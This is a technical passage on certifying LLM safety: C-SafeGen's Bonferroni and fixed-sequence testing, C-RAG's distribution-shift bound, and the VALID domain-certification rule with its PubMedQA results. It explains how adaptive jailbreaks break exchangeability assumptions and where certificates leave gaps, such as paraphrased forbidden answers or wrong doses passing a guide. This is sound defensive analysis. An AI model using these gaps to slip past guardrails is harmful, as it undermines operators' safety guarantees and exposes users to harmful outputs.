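C-SafeGen's Theorem 2 corrects for testing several settings. For each setting, the operator tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the target r and computes a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of results at least this good if the hypothesis were true. The operator divides the total error probability δ among the settings and certifies those whose p-value is no larger than their share. With equal shares, this is the Bonferroni correction.

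For a target of 1 percent and δ = 0.05, a single setting needs 299 outputs without a failure. If δ is split equally among ten settings, each has a share of 0.005 and needs 528 such outputs. With 100 settings, each needs 757. The sample required per setting grows slowly with the number of settings.

The proof in C-SafeGen multiplies probabilities as if the tests were independent, but they usually aren't, because the operator tries every setting on the same prompts. The conclusion still holds because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Angelopoulos and colleagues explicitly allow dependent tests.

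They also describe a method that needs no correction. Before seeing the calibration data, the operator ranks the settings, for example from strictest to most lenient. The operator then tests each in order at the full δ and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. To certify any bad setting, the procedure must first pass the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. With either method, the operator can then pick any certified setting, such as the most helpful, and can use the same data to choose it.

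Kang and colleagues tested Theorem 2 with a target of 0.10 on AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The observed risk was below 0.10 at every setting they evaluated, and it was lower and more stable at stricter settings. A target of 0.10 is lenient, since 29 outputs without a failure are enough to certify one setting at 95 percent confidence. As in their other experiments, the scores came from a guardrail, not from independent labels.

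### When future prompts differ from the calibration prompts

These bounds assume that the calibration prompts and future prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. Papers often assume a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that the order of the prompts carries no information. If someone shuffled the calibration prompts together with next month's prompts, nobody could tell which were which.

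Users who adapt to the system violate this condition. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds half the time but appears in only one prompt in 100,000 while the operator collects calibration data. It adds 0.0005 percentage points to the average risk, and a sample of 300 prompts will almost certainly miss it. If someone then posts it on a forum and it grows to 10 percent of traffic, at least 5 percent of outputs will be harmful, even though the system has not changed and the operator correctly calculated a 1 percent bound on the average risk.

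Putting attacks in the calibration set helps only against similar attacks. The attack strings in C-SafeGen's experiments were optimised against the language model, whereas a real attacker can try prompts against the whole system, including its guardrail, and keep the ones that work. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new queries and attack strategies may invalidate their bounds.

*C-RAG* extends the bound to limited changes in the prompts. It measures the change by the Hellinger distance ρ, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Even with no observed risk and an unlimited calibration set, the bound is then

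ρ²(2 − ρ²)

which is about 2 percent at ρ = 0.1 and 8 percent at ρ = 0.2. This is the largest share of traffic that could have moved to prompts on which the system always fails. In tests on four text-generation datasets, the bounds remained informative up to a distance of about 0.2. The forum example has a distance of 0.22. An operator also has to choose ρ before knowing how users will behave, so the extended bound is only as reliable as that guess.

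### A bound that holds for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) avoids the assumption about future prompts by bounding the probability of a given output under every possible prompt. The method is for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. It uses a guide, a small language model trained only on text from the intended domain. The guide gives each text y a probability g(y) without seeing the user's prompt, so no prompt can change that value.

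The rule, called VALID, draws a reply from the main model and accepts it if

log₂[p(y|x) / g(y)] ≤ k × |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens and k is a threshold. In other words, the main model's probability per token, averaged geometrically, may be at most 2ᵏ times the guide's. After N rejected drafts, the system abstains.

An accepted reply has p(y|x) ≤ 2^(k|y|) g(y), and the system has at most N chances to draw it. The probability that the system returns y is therefore at most

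N × 2^(k|y|) × g(y)

This bound does not depend on the prompt x, so it also holds for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. It does require a limit on the number of drafts. VALID is a 0/1 filter, so unlimited redrafting would multiply each accepted text's probability by 1/Z(x), and an attacker could make that factor very large by finding a prompt with a tiny Z. With at most N drafts, the factor cannot exceed N.

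For example, take k = 5, one draft, and a 20-token off-topic reply with a guide probability of 0.01 per token. The bound is (32 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰. For a reply of five such tokens, the bound rises to about 0.003. For an on-topic reply with a guide probability of 0.2 per token, the formula gives a value above 1, so the certificate does not restrict it.

### What domain certification achieved

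In their medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a 184-million-parameter guide trained on medical research questions. They used questions and answers on other subjects as the forbidden outputs. With one draft, every forbidden answer in the test set had a bound of at most 10⁻⁵ when the rule rejected 15 percent of acceptable medical answers.

They also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a medical question benchmark. A question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the rule accepted the reference answer.

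| Certificate | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Long texts have tiny probabilities, so a system could write a forbidden answer every time, in different words, while the probability of each exact wording stayed far below 10⁻¹⁰. A small bound on each output is therefore limited reassurance by itself. It is more informative to compare the bound with the main model's own probability for the same text under an ordinary prompt. With a threshold that rejected 10 percent of acceptable medical answers, the bound was at least a million times lower than the main model's probability for 99 percent of the forbidden answers.

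The certificate bounds the probability of each forbidden output separately, not the total probability of all of them. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so it would produce any particular forbidden response at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But for a million forbidden responses, the same certificate allows a total probability of up to 0.1 percent per request, or about 315,000 forbidden responses a year.

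In principle, an operator could add up the bounds for all forbidden replies. For forbidden replies of 20 tokens at k = 5, the total is at most N × 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the guide writes any of them. 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, so the total would be useful only if the guide's probability were below 10⁻³⁰, and sampling could not confirm that. The researchers regard the sum as intractable and instead report the largest bound in a finite test set. The bound on each tested text holds for all prompts, but forbidden texts outside the test set may have higher bounds.

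Another weakness is that the guide assigns probabilities to replies without using the prompt. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to a question about showering, but a tax guide gives it the same probability in both cases. A small guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical system could recommend a dangerous dose and still pass the rule. The method therefore restricts the subject of a reply more reliably than its harmfulness. It is poorly suited to a general-purpose chatbot, because a guide trained on all the subjects the chatbot should discuss would also give higher probabilities to much of the text the chatbot should not write.
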